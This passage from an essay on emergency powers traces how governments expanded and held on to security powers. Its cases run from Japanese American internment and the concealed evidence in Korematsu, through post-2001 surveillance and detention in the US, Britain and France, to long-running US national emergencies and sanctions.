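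Commanders also mattered. DeWitt resisted even small changes to his exclusion orders. Lieutenant General Delos Emmons, who took over in Hawaii soon after the attack, argued for treating people as loyal unless evidence showed otherwise. When Washington pressed him for mass removal, he raised problems of labour and transport until the pressure faded. These explanations would all account for milder treatment in Hawaii, so comparing it with the West Coast cannot show how much each one mattered. Emmons might have lost the argument if the labour shortage had not been real. However, the danger itself cannot explain the difference, because treatment was milder in Hawaii, which had already been attacked.

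Emmons also had a power that DeWitt lacked. Hawaii's governor had placed the islands under martial law within hours of the attack and suspended habeas corpus, so the Army already controlled daily life for everyone. Although this emergency power was more sweeping, far fewer people were detained because of their ancestry. But military courts replaced civilian criminal courts, even for offences unrelated to the war. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's ruling in *Ex Parte White* (1944) describes how a military court tried a civilian for embezzlement and refused him a jury. The Supreme Court declared such trials illegal in *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946), after the war had ended, as the Judiciary History Center's *Martial Law in Hawaii* explains. Emmons "clung tenaciously" to martial law, according to the 100th Infantry Battalion Veterans Education Center's *Battle of the Home Front*.

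When the Army asked Hawaii for 1,500 Japanese American volunteers in January 1943, about 10,000 came forward. Recruiters in the mainland camps met doubt and resentment. Internment on the mainland was nowhere near what Posner and Vermeule call the frontier, where a government can gain security only by giving up liberty. It took away a great deal of liberty and probably reduced security too, since it tied up guards and alienated willing soldiers.

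### What the Supreme Court heard

Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, deliberately broke DeWitt's curfew on Japanese Americans and the exclusion order. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (June 1943), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his curfew conviction and avoided the question of exclusion. The justices reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress and the president wide discretion in war, and that they could not reject the military's judgement that there was no quick way to separate disloyal people from loyal ones.

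That judgement depended on facts that the government had misrepresented. The government told the Court that the coast had faced a serious threat of invasion. The legal historian Eric Muller found in *Hirabayashi and the Invasion Evasion* that military officials neither foresaw an invasion nor were planning for one when they ordered mass action against Japanese Americans.

The lawyers also knew that naval intelligence had favoured selective removal. Less than two months before the ruling, Edward Ennis, who ran the Justice Department's unit for enemy aliens, sent a memorandum to Solicitor General Charles Fahy, the government's advocate before the Court. The memorandum, *Japanese Brief* (Department of Justice, 1943), warned that hiding Ringle's view "might approximate the suppression of evidence". Fahy did not tell the justices about it. Ennis also guessed that the Navy's officers had not spoken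 up in early 1942 because their own secretary was agitated about a fifth column, removal was the Army's business, and keeping quiet seemed safer.

The War Department, meanwhile, was rewriting its evidence. In the first printing of DeWitt's report, in April 1943, he said that lack of time had not been the problem, because nobody could ever have reliably separated the loyal from the disloyal. This undercut the government's claim that there was no time for hearings, and it could have struck a court as plain racism. According to the Densho Encyclopedia's article *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*, Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy had the passage changed, and his staff and DeWitt's collected the copies and burned them with the drafts and notes, but missed one of the ten.

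The altered report came out in January 1944, in time for the next case, that of Fred Korematsu, a Californian welder who had refused to leave his home area. Burling and Ennis drafted a footnote for the government's brief to tell the Court that DeWitt's account of radio signalling conflicted with information the Justice Department possessed. Fahy changed "information" to the Department's "views", which made a factual contradiction look like a difference of opinion. Burling protested that the statements were contrary to "detailed information in our possession and we ought to say so". After the War Department also objected, the final version left out the details.

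In *Korematsu v. United States* (December 1944), the Court upheld the exclusion six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that courts must view laws aimed at one race with the greatest suspicion, but he accepted the claim of military necessity. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, objecting that the Court had no evidence with which to test that claim. He also warned that a precedent approving the order would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official who could plausibly claim an emergency. Gross has much the same worry about courts that bend the law to fit a crisis.

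The lack of evidence was partly deliberate. An internal Department of Justice memorandum records Fahy's decision that government lawyers should make every effort to avoid a trial of the facts behind the removal and detention. At such a trial, Ringle or an FCC engineer, under cross-examination, might well have discredited the radio stories and the claim that the loyal could not be separated from the disloyal. That weakens the argument, which a defender of deference could make, that no court can detect what a government conceals in its files and that the remedy is honest lawyers rather than bolder judges. Judges who defer because the executive knows more also need some reason to think it is passing on what it knows.

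On the same day as *Korematsu*, the Court ruled unanimously for Mitsuye Endo, whose loyalty the government conceded. It held that the War Relocation Authority could not detain a loyal citizen because no law authorized the detention, and it did not decide the constitutional question. The War Department had announced the end of the exclusion one day earlier.

The executive had been slow too. By the spring of 1943, Stimson, McCloy and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, had concluded there was no military reason to keep loyal people off the coast, but they did not say so in public. Stimson told the Cabinet in May 1944, and Roosevelt waited until after the November election to act. *Ending the Exclusion*, by the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, concludes that political considerations kept the policy going long after the officials who had first believed in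 it no longer did. As a result, most of the people in the camps spent about another year and a half there.

### Correction after forty years

The last camp closed in March 1946, soon after the war ended, but the legal authority for internment lasted longer. President Gerald Ford formally ended Executive Order 9066 only in 1976, and *Korematsu* remained a precedent. A 1948 law compensated people for some lost property but not for lost liberty or earnings.

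Researchers found the proof of concealment partly by chance. In 1982 Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the Commission who had been in the camps, noticed an unfamiliar bound volume on an archivist's desk. It was the tenth copy of DeWitt's original report, with the War Department's corrections in the margins. Peter Irons, a legal scholar studying the wartime cases, was searching the archives at the same time. Their discoveries allowed Korematsu, Hirabayashi and a third man, Minoru Yasui, to petition for *coram nobis*, a procedure for reopening an old conviction that rested on a serious error of fact.

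Judge Marilyn Patel overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after the government declined to contest the charges of misconduct on their merits. The government did contest them in Hirabayashi's case, at a two-week hearing in 1985, but it lost, and by 1987 courts had overturned both of his convictions. Lower courts cannot overrule the Supreme Court, so these rulings left its legal reasoning in place.

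The Commission heard more than 750 witnesses and reported in 1983 that military necessity had not justified the order. It blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". In the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, Congress formally apologized and granted $20,000 to each survivor. The government eventually paid about $1.6 billion to 82,219 people, but many of those it had interned had died by then.

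The Justice Department took even longer to admit its own part. In May 2011, Acting Solicitor General Neal Katyal publicly acknowledged that two government lawyers had warned Fahy about suppressing evidence and that he had done nothing (Savage, 2011).

The Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), a case about President Donald Trump's ban on entry by nationals of several mostly Muslim countries. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and had no place in law under the Constitution. The same opinion upheld the ban by five votes to four, deferring considerably to the president on national security. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of repeating *Korematsu*'s logic by accepting a national security claim without looking hard at the motive behind it. Roberts replied that forcing citizens into camps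 because of their race had nothing in common with a neutrally worded policy on admitting foreigners. The two policies did differ greatly in their effects on people, but neutral wording is the weaker part of his answer, since Executive Order 9066 did not mention the Japanese either.

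## Oversight reports: surveillance and detention after September 2001

The researchers who exposed the wartime deception about internment worked from old files, about forty years later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people with security clearances examined some of the new powers while agencies were still using them. Congress told the Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate abuses. In 2007 it created an independent agency of five members, no more than three from one party, to weigh counterterrorism measures against liberty. Both bodies' findings help test Posner and Vermeule's claim that giving a government more power can increase security.

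The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's first full study was its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). To prepare it, Board members read secret court opinions and watched the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, demonstrate its system. Intelligence officials checked draft passages for factual errors but did not review the conclusions. However, the Board gained this access late. All its seats were empty from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office only a week before a leak made the telephone programme public.

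### The Patriot Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. The House of Representatives had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, with only Russ Feingold of Wisconsin against. Earlier that month the House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill, but Republican leaders replaced it overnight with a text close to the Senate's. Many members had little time to read the new text before voting. Letters containing anthrax had also just forced Congress to close some offices.

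Officials had wanted parts of the Act for years. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, but Congress left this out of its 1996 terrorism law. In 2000 the administration proposed extending the rules for tracing telephone numbers to internet traffic. Bills against money laundering stalled the same year. The attacks gave these proposals a majority. The Act was therefore only partly a response to what had gone wrong in September 2001, though that does not make the proposals bad ideas.

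Congress set sixteen of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It kept end dates for the other two, roving wiretaps and Section 215, which covered business records, and for a 2004 power to watch a "lone wolf", a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a group.

Other provisions never had an end date. One lets police search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year, federal courts counted 11,129 requests for such searches or for more time before telling the owner, and only 51 concerned terrorism. Another provision made it easier for the FBI to use national security letters to demand telephone, bank or credit records without a judge's approval.

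In 2006 Congress ordered an audit of the FBI's national security letters, and the inspector general reported a year later. The FBI had used the letters to make about 143,000 requests from 2003 to 2005. When his staff checked 77 case files in four field offices, about a fifth contained a possible violation that the FBI had not reported. Agents had also sent telephone companies more than 700 letters claiming urgent circumstances, often when there was no emergency. The auditors could use a sample of files to estimate how often agents broke the rules, but they relied largely on the agents themselves to judge whether national security letters were useful, and the agents called them indispensable.

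### Section 215 and the telephone records

Before 2001 the FBI could obtain business records in intelligence cases only from transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. It also needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things" and dropped the requirement for facts about the person. Librarians protested most loudly, because the new wording covered library borrowing records. In 2006 Congress tightened the test slightly by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation.

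The NSA's telephone programme had begun without Section 215. In October 2001 Bush secretly authorized the agency to collect Americans' call records in bulk, with no court order. In May 2006 his administration asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government, to approve the collection under Section 215. The government's reasoning had three steps:

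1. Terrorists' calls are hidden among everyone else's, and investigators cannot know in advance which ones will matter.
2. To find them, analysts need a complete set of records to search.
3. The whole set is therefore "relevant" to terrorism investigations, even though nearly every record in it concerns an innocent person.

The court agreed, and renewed its order about every ninety days. Until August 2013, no judge had written an opinion explaining how the statute allowed this.

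Telephone companies handed over the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. An analyst who had reasonable suspicion about one number could look up everyone it had called, everyone those people had called, and then one step further. The Oversight Board calculated that if each number has 75 new contacts, the third step reaches 75 × 75 × 75, or more than 420,000 numbers.

Congress renewed Section 215 repeatedly while this went on, as the dates that Liu collects make clear.

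| Date Section 215 would expire | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended it to 3 February 2006 |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended it to 10 March 2006 |
| 10 March 2006 | Renewed it to 31 December 2009, with changes |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended it to 28 February 2010 in a defence spending law |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended it to 28 February 2011 |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended it to 27 May 2011 |
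| 27 May 2011 | Extended it to 1 June 2015 |
| 1 June 2015 | Let it lapse for a day, then renewed it to 15 December 2019 and banned bulk collection |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended it to 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | Let it lapse |

Before the disclosure in 2013, most legislators who voted did not understand what they were renewing. The intelligence committees knew, and the administration prepared secret briefing papers for other members, but in 2011 the House committee did not share its copy with them. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, could not reveal secrets, but he warned in May 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had interpreted the law. If the meaning of a power is secret, a vote to renew it can satisfy a sunset clause without giving the legislature a real choice.

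The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Officials defended it by saying that NSA surveillance had helped in 54 terrorism cases around the world. Only twelve of the cases involved the telephone records. The Oversight Board examined those twelve using classified files and found none in which the records had made "a concrete difference" to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He had not planned an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him without them.

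Three of the five members also concluded that the programme was illegal. In a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Civil Liberties Board Completely Destroys Arguments* (2014), they wrote that the programme bore "almost no resemblance" to the requests for relevant records that Section 215 described. They accepted that officials had acted in good faith. The secret court had learned in 2009 that the NSA was checking incoming records daily against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. However, the Board found no sign that anyone had used the records against political opponents.

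The two dissenting members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test. Investigators can learn from a search that finds no American contacts that a foreign plot does not reach into the country, and a tool may be useful only once in many years. This argument is fair for rare attacks, but it would justify almost any collection of records, much as Cheney's one percent rule would justify almost any response. The agencies had readily claimed successes, so the absence of a convincing one after seven years is fairly strong evidence that the programme added little.

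A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorized the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to request those linked to a particular suspect. This narrower program still brought in more than 500 million records in 2017, some of which the companies had no authority to hand over. The NSA deleted its collection in 2018 and shut the program down soon afterwards. The Oversight Board later reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information that the bureau did not already have.

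Section 215 then expired almost by accident. On 16 March 2020, a day after the deadline, the Senate passed a 77-day extension, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020). House members returned to vote on pandemic relief but left without considering the extension. *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (Klitenic and Serafino 2020) describes a fuller renewal that the Senate approved in May. House leaders dropped that bill after President Trump threatened to veto it. He was angry about the FBI's use of a different power to wiretap his former campaign adviser Carter Page, where the inspector general had found 17 significant errors and omissions.

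After the lapse, the law on business records returned to its pre-Patriot Act wording, although the FBI may still use Section 215 for investigations that began, or offences that took place, before March 2020. This is close to a full return and counts against a strict reading of Higgs's ratchet, but it took more than eighteen years and an illegal leak. The government can still buy much personal data from commercial brokers, a practice that civil liberties groups want Congress to stop, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

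### Section 702 and its lapse in 2026

Bush's secret programme had also intercepted the contents of international calls and emails without warrants. Congress gave key parts of this interception a legal basis in 2008 through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the secret court each year to approve their general procedures. The agencies then choose individual targets without further court orders and compel American companies to hand over the targets' messages. Each target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025.

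The Oversight Board that dismissed the telephone programme found the Section 702 programme valuable. In a second report, in July 2014, it reviewed the agencies' claimed successes and counted about thirty cases in which Section 702 surveillance had first alerted investigators to unknown terrorists or plots. In one case, in September 2009, the NSA was reading the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when a man in the United States wrote to ask about making explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi and arrested him before he and two friends could bomb the New York subway. Because the Board had similar access to both programmes and judged their value differently, neither finding is easy to dismiss as bias.

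Officials now often say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, a figure repeated in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). This is a weaker measure because it shows heavy use, but not how much the president would fail to learn without Section 702.

The main abuse has involved Americans' messages. When a target writes to an American, the NSA collects that message too, and FBI agents may search the stored messages for Americans' names without a warrant. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules between 2020 and early 2022. Agents looked up racial justice protesters, people suspected of taking part in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI changed its systems and Congress tightened the rules in 2024, the official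 count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

The count may be too low, because auditors cannot check searches that nobody logged. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that in March 2026 the secret court objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The court still allowed another year of surveillance, and the administration missed its own September deadline for reviewing the ruling for release. A president can weaken this kind of oversight without changing the law that created it. Trump dismissed the Oversight Board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum and unable to investigate.

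Critics want a judge to approve each search of Section 702 data for an American's communications. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains that one federal court has required this, in a case now on appeal. Supporters of the current rules answer, in CSIS's *Section 702*, that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. The dispute has come up at nearly every renewal of the law.

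| Date Section 702 would expire | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Extended it to 31 December 2017 |
| 31 December 2017 | Extended it to 19 January 2018, then renewed it to 31 December 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended it to 19 April 2024 in the annual defence law |
| 19 April 2024 | Renewed it a day later for two years, with changes |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended it to 30 April |
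| 30 April 2026 | Extended it to 12 June |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse |

The usual bargaining failed in 2026, and Section 702 lapsed partly because legislators distrusted the person who would run the programme. The House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April for a three-year renewal without a warrant rule, but on 5 June the Senate refused by 52 votes to 47 to take it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had helped to start mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's perceived enemies, and Democrats who had supported Section 702 would not extend it while Pulte was Trump's choice. A temporary extension failed in the House by 218 votes to 198, as AP's *A key US government surveillance program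 is set to expire* (2026) reported.

Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) disputes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's warning that a lapse would be "devastating". Little changed at first, because the 2008 law lets court approvals run for their full term. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, and companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. The new director, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. But we can't judge from this how useful Section 702 is, because the government has not yet had to do without it.

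From March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Republican committee chairmen have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. By early December 2026 Congress had not restored the law. Some members hoped to add it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if they waited.

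### Detention: Hamdi and Boumediene

In the months after the attacks, federal officers arrested 762 foreigners on immigration charges in connection with the investigation. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2003 that the FBI took 80 days on average to clear them, and that guards at a Brooklyn jail had slammed some detainees against walls. The jail's managers said that most of the relevant videotapes no longer existed, but the inspector general's staff then found more than 300 of them, and the recordings supported many of the detainees' complaints.

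Prisoners the government held as enemy fighters had no such inspector at first. Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan in 2001, spent more than two years in military jails without charge, most of that time without a lawyer. The government's evidence was a short statement by a Pentagon official who had no first-hand knowledge of the capture.

In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected the claim that the executive could hold Hamdi on this basis. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's leading opinion accepted that Congress had authorized the detention of enemy fighters by voting for military force in September 2001. But she wrote that a citizen must be able to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker, because a state of war is not "a blank check for the President". In *Korematsu*, the justices had let the government avoid having its facts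 contested in this way. Hamdi never got his hearing. Four months after the ruling, the government sent him to Saudi Arabia on condition that he give up his citizenship.

Most prisoners were foreigners held at the American naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that they could file habeas corpus petitions, and Congress passed laws in 2005 and 2006 to stop them. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution guaranteed them this right and that Congress had not provided an adequate substitute. Lakhdar Boumediene was one of six Algerians whom Bosnian police had arrested over an alleged plot to bomb the American embassy in Sarajevo. The American government had dropped that allegation by November 2008, when a judge reviewed the rest of its case. He found that the case against five of the men rested on a single unnamed source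 and ordered the release of those five, who had been in custody for about seven years.

Guantánamo detainees won most of the early hearings. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington began telling trial judges to give the government's evidence more weight, and detainees rarely won after that. Presidents released far more prisoners than judges did, and by January 2025 about 15 of the roughly 780 men held there remained. The 2001 authorization for military force has no end date, and presidents still renew the national emergency declared that month every year.

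Detention probably prevented some violence. The director of national intelligence has classed about 17 percent of released prisoners as confirmed to have returned to terrorism or insurgency. That implies some of the men were dangerous and most may not have been, but the office does not publish the case files, so outsiders cannot check its count.

Access mattered even more for the CIA's secret prisons. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee read over six million pages of the agency's files. The summary they published in 2014 rejected the CIA's claims about all twenty of the main successes it had credited to brutal interrogation. The CIA disputed this, and pointed out that the staff had interviewed none of its officers. The committee had begun its inquiry after learning that in 2005 the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

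### Britain: the Belmarsh judgment and control orders

In December 2001, Britain passed a law that let the home secretary hold foreign, but not British, terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if they could not be deported, for example because they might face torture at home. The government derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights and detained fewer than twenty men, many of them in Belmarsh prison in London.

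In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled against the policy by eight to one. Most of the judges reasoned that the detention was disproportionate because it did not match the danger the government described. British citizens could pose the same threat, yet the law left them free, and a foreign suspect could leave prison by moving to any country that would take him. David Cole had criticized the same bias against foreigners in American policy. Lord Hoffmann went further than the other judges and denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation.

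The judges could declare the law incompatible with human rights but could not strike it down, so the men stayed in custody until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005. The new control orders let the government impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors and phone use. They were milder than prison but also applied to British citizens, so removing the discrimination widened the group of people the state could restrict without a trial. The courts later ruled out 18-hour curfews and required the government to tell suspects enough of the case against them to answer it.

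The government used control orders on 52 people in six years, and seven of them absconded. David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed terrorism laws with access to secret files, concluded in 2012 that the orders had helped protect the public from some dangerous men. By then Parliament had replaced them with a weaker measure that lasted two years at most and did not allow forced relocation. Parliament restored forced relocation in 2015 and raised the maximum to five years in 2021.

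### France: from emergency to ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks in and around Paris that killed 130 people. A 1955 law from the Algerian war let officials search homes and confine people to house arrest without a judge's approval. Parliament extended the emergency within a week, with six votes against in the National Assembly and none in the Senate, and renewed it five more times. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and Parliament renewed the emergency instead.

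French legislators watched these powers more closely than Congress had watched Section 215. The government had to report its measures to Parliament, and the Assembly's law committee tracked them from the first weeks. By February 2016, police had carried out more than 3,200 searches and seized several hundred weapons, but the searches had led to only a handful of terrorism investigations. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that July that the emergency had been of limited use and that its effect had faded quickly. The early searches had surprised people already known to the police, but later targets had time to prepare.

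Officials also used the powers for other purposes. They put at least two dozen climate activists under house arrest during the 2015 Paris climate conference and kept hundreds of people away from protests against a labour law in 2016. The government defended these measures by arguing that police busy with terrorism could not also manage unruly crowds.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after nearly two years, more than 4,400 searches and about 750 house arrests. A law that President Emmanuel Macron had signed two days earlier put softer versions of the emergency's main powers into ordinary law. Police need a judge's permission to search a home under the new law. Officials can no longer confine a suspect to a house, but they can forbid him to leave his town and make him report to the police every day. They can also close places of worship and set up security zones around events. Parliament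 set these four powers to expire in December 2020, extended them by seven months, and made them permanent in July 2021.

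## Counts of declarations: American national emergencies that do not end

Unlike the French government, American presidents have often left a state of emergency in force for decades. In October 1973 a committee of senators reported that the United States had four declared national emergencies in force. The oldest dated from March 1933, so most Americans had lived their whole lives under a declared emergency.

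*Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), by the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, traces four national emergencies to very different events. Franklin Roosevelt declared the first to close the banks during the Great Depression. Harry Truman declared the second in December 1950, during the Korean War, and nobody ended it after the truce of 1953. Richard Nixon declared the third in 1970 over a postal strike, and the declaration allowed him to use military reservists to move the mail. He declared the fourth in 1971 over an international monetary crisis.

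These declarations activated 470 provisions of federal law, which allowed a president to seize property, control transport and communications, restrict travel and impose martial law. The committee's chairmen, Frank Church and Charles Mathias, wrote that the provisions gave "enough authority to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes". No office in the government had a complete list of the provisions, so the committee's staff compiled one. Presidents had never used most of them, but any president could have done so by issuing an order.

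The committee also described how Woodrow Wilson, after the First World War, asked Congress to repeal the emergency laws it had passed for him, and Congress kept only two. One was the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the wartime law that Roosevelt used in 1933 to close the banks in peacetime. Higgs's ratchet can work even when only a few emergency laws remain, if a later president can put one to a new use.

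### The National Emergencies Act and its broken veto

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act (NEA), which the House first passed by 388 votes to 5 and President Gerald Ford signed in September 1976. It did not cancel the four old declarations, but two years later it switched off the powers they had activated. For future emergencies it set up a procedure:

1. The president declares an emergency, tells Congress at once and publishes the declaration.
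2. The president names the statutes he intends to use. A declaration no longer activates every emergency law together.
3. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary.
4. Each chamber of Congress meets every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. Under the original Act, a simple majority in both chambers could end it without the president's signature.

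The Act does not define an emergency, so the first step depends entirely on the president's judgement. The Act partly meets Rossiter's demand that someone other than the holder of the powers decide when they end, but it relied on the fourth step to do so.

The Supreme Court removed that step in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, to stay in the United States, but the House of Representatives voted to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. That reasoning invalidated the "legislative veto" in many statutes, including the NEA. In 1985 Congress amended the Act so that Congress can end an emergency only by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

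With every member voting, Congress used to need 218 of 435 representatives and 51 of 100 senators to end an emergency. If the president vetoes the attempt, it now needs two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, to override him. The president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators, and his own party nearly always has more than that.

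Congress ignored the six-monthly reviews, and neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until 2019, more than thirty years after the new rule took effect. In February 2019, after a 35-day partial government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border instead of the $5.7 billion he wanted. He declared a national emergency at the border the day he signed the spending law. The declaration activated a statute that let the Pentagon spend money meant for other military construction, and the Pentagon later moved $3.6 billion to the barriers.

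The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency. The Senate agreed by 59 votes to 41, with twelve Republicans joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds of those voting. Trump also vetoed a second attempt that autumn, and Congress could not override him. The emergency lasted until President Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office.

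Under the original 1976 procedure, the first two votes would have been enough to end the emergency. The old rule might still not have stopped the wall, because some Republican senators might have voted differently if their votes had been certain to take effect. But Congress is unlikely to have a more favourable dispute than this one. It concerned spending, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, and Congress had just refused the money.

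Congress has ended one national emergency by law, the COVID-19 emergency. Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, a month before his administration had planned to end the emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress can now end an emergency most easily when the president does not object.

### Most national emergencies are sanctions

The usual source for counts is *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute at New York University that campaigns for tighter limits on emergency powers. It records 91 declarations between November 1979 and 24 June 2026. On that date, 47 of them had been declared or renewed within the past year. Half of those 47 were more than eleven years old, dating from April 2015 or earlier.

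Other counts differ. *National Emergencies*, a paper by the Conference Board, a business research group, put the number at 52 in June 2025, and *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, from the newsletter The Preamble, put it at 48. Part of the difference probably comes from orders whose status is unclear. For example, no president seems to have renewed or formally ended the 2009 swine flu emergency, which by law should have lapsed after a year. Several orders from 2024 and 2025 may have extended older emergencies rather than started new ones.

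The total has grown however it is counted. Aftergood (2019) reported in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* that the Congressional Research Service had counted 30 emergencies in force in February 2019.

These numbers are high mainly because American law requires a president to declare a national emergency before imposing most economic sanctions. About nine tenths of the 47 rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which was another reform. Presidents had been using the Trading with the Enemy Act in peacetime, so Congress limited that law's main economic powers to declared wars and passed IEEPA as a narrower law for other crises.

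To use IEEPA, a president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, and declare an emergency over it. The president can then freeze foreign property and block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Typically, the Treasury publishes the names of foreign officials or companies, banks freeze their assets in the United States, and Americans may no longer do business with them. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules risks up to twenty years in prison.

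The 47 emergencies divide roughly as follows, by their main purpose:

| Main purpose | In force, June 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, tariffs or shipping rules aimed at one country or region | 29 | Iran, Belarus, Cuba |
| Sanctions for kinds of conduct abroad | 10 | Terrorism, cyberattacks, drug trafficking |
| Rules on American trade, investment or technology | 5 | Export controls, tariffs over trade deficits |
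| Domestic or military powers | 3 | September 2001 attacks, energy, southern border |

Most Americans never notice the emergencies in the first two groups. An emergency declared to impose sanctions on Belarus does not suspend anyone's right to speak or vote, and Congress generally supports such sanctions. Because most of the 47 emergencies concern foreign policy, the total is weak evidence that the United States lives in a permanent state of exception, in Agamben's sense.

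Some sanctions also affect people at home, so the division is not perfect. In December 2001 the Treasury used the emergency over terrorist financing to freeze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, then the largest Muslim charity in the United States. The freeze closed the charity without a trial, seven years before a jury convicted its leaders in 2008 of supporting Hamas.

Presidents can also use an old emergency for a purpose nobody had in mind when it was declared. Barack Obama declared one in 2015 to punish foreign hackers. In 2023 Biden relied on it for part of an order on AI, which directed officials to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train powerful models. In 2017, when the Air Force was short of pilots, Trump used the emergency declared in September 2001 to let it recall retired ones.

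According to The Conference Board, which draws on Congressional Research Service data, emergencies using IEEPA had lasted nearly nine years on average by January 2024. The oldest, declared in 1979 after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, is still in force, although the hostages went home in January 1981. Emergencies sometimes last because the underlying dispute continues, and presidents have had other reasons to renew this one in their relations with Iran.

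That explanation does not fit every case. In 2014 Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency protecting Iraqi oil funds but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026. Another emergency, declared in August 2001, kept export controls in force after Congress let the underlying law expire. Congress passed a permanent replacement for most of that law in 2018, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency.

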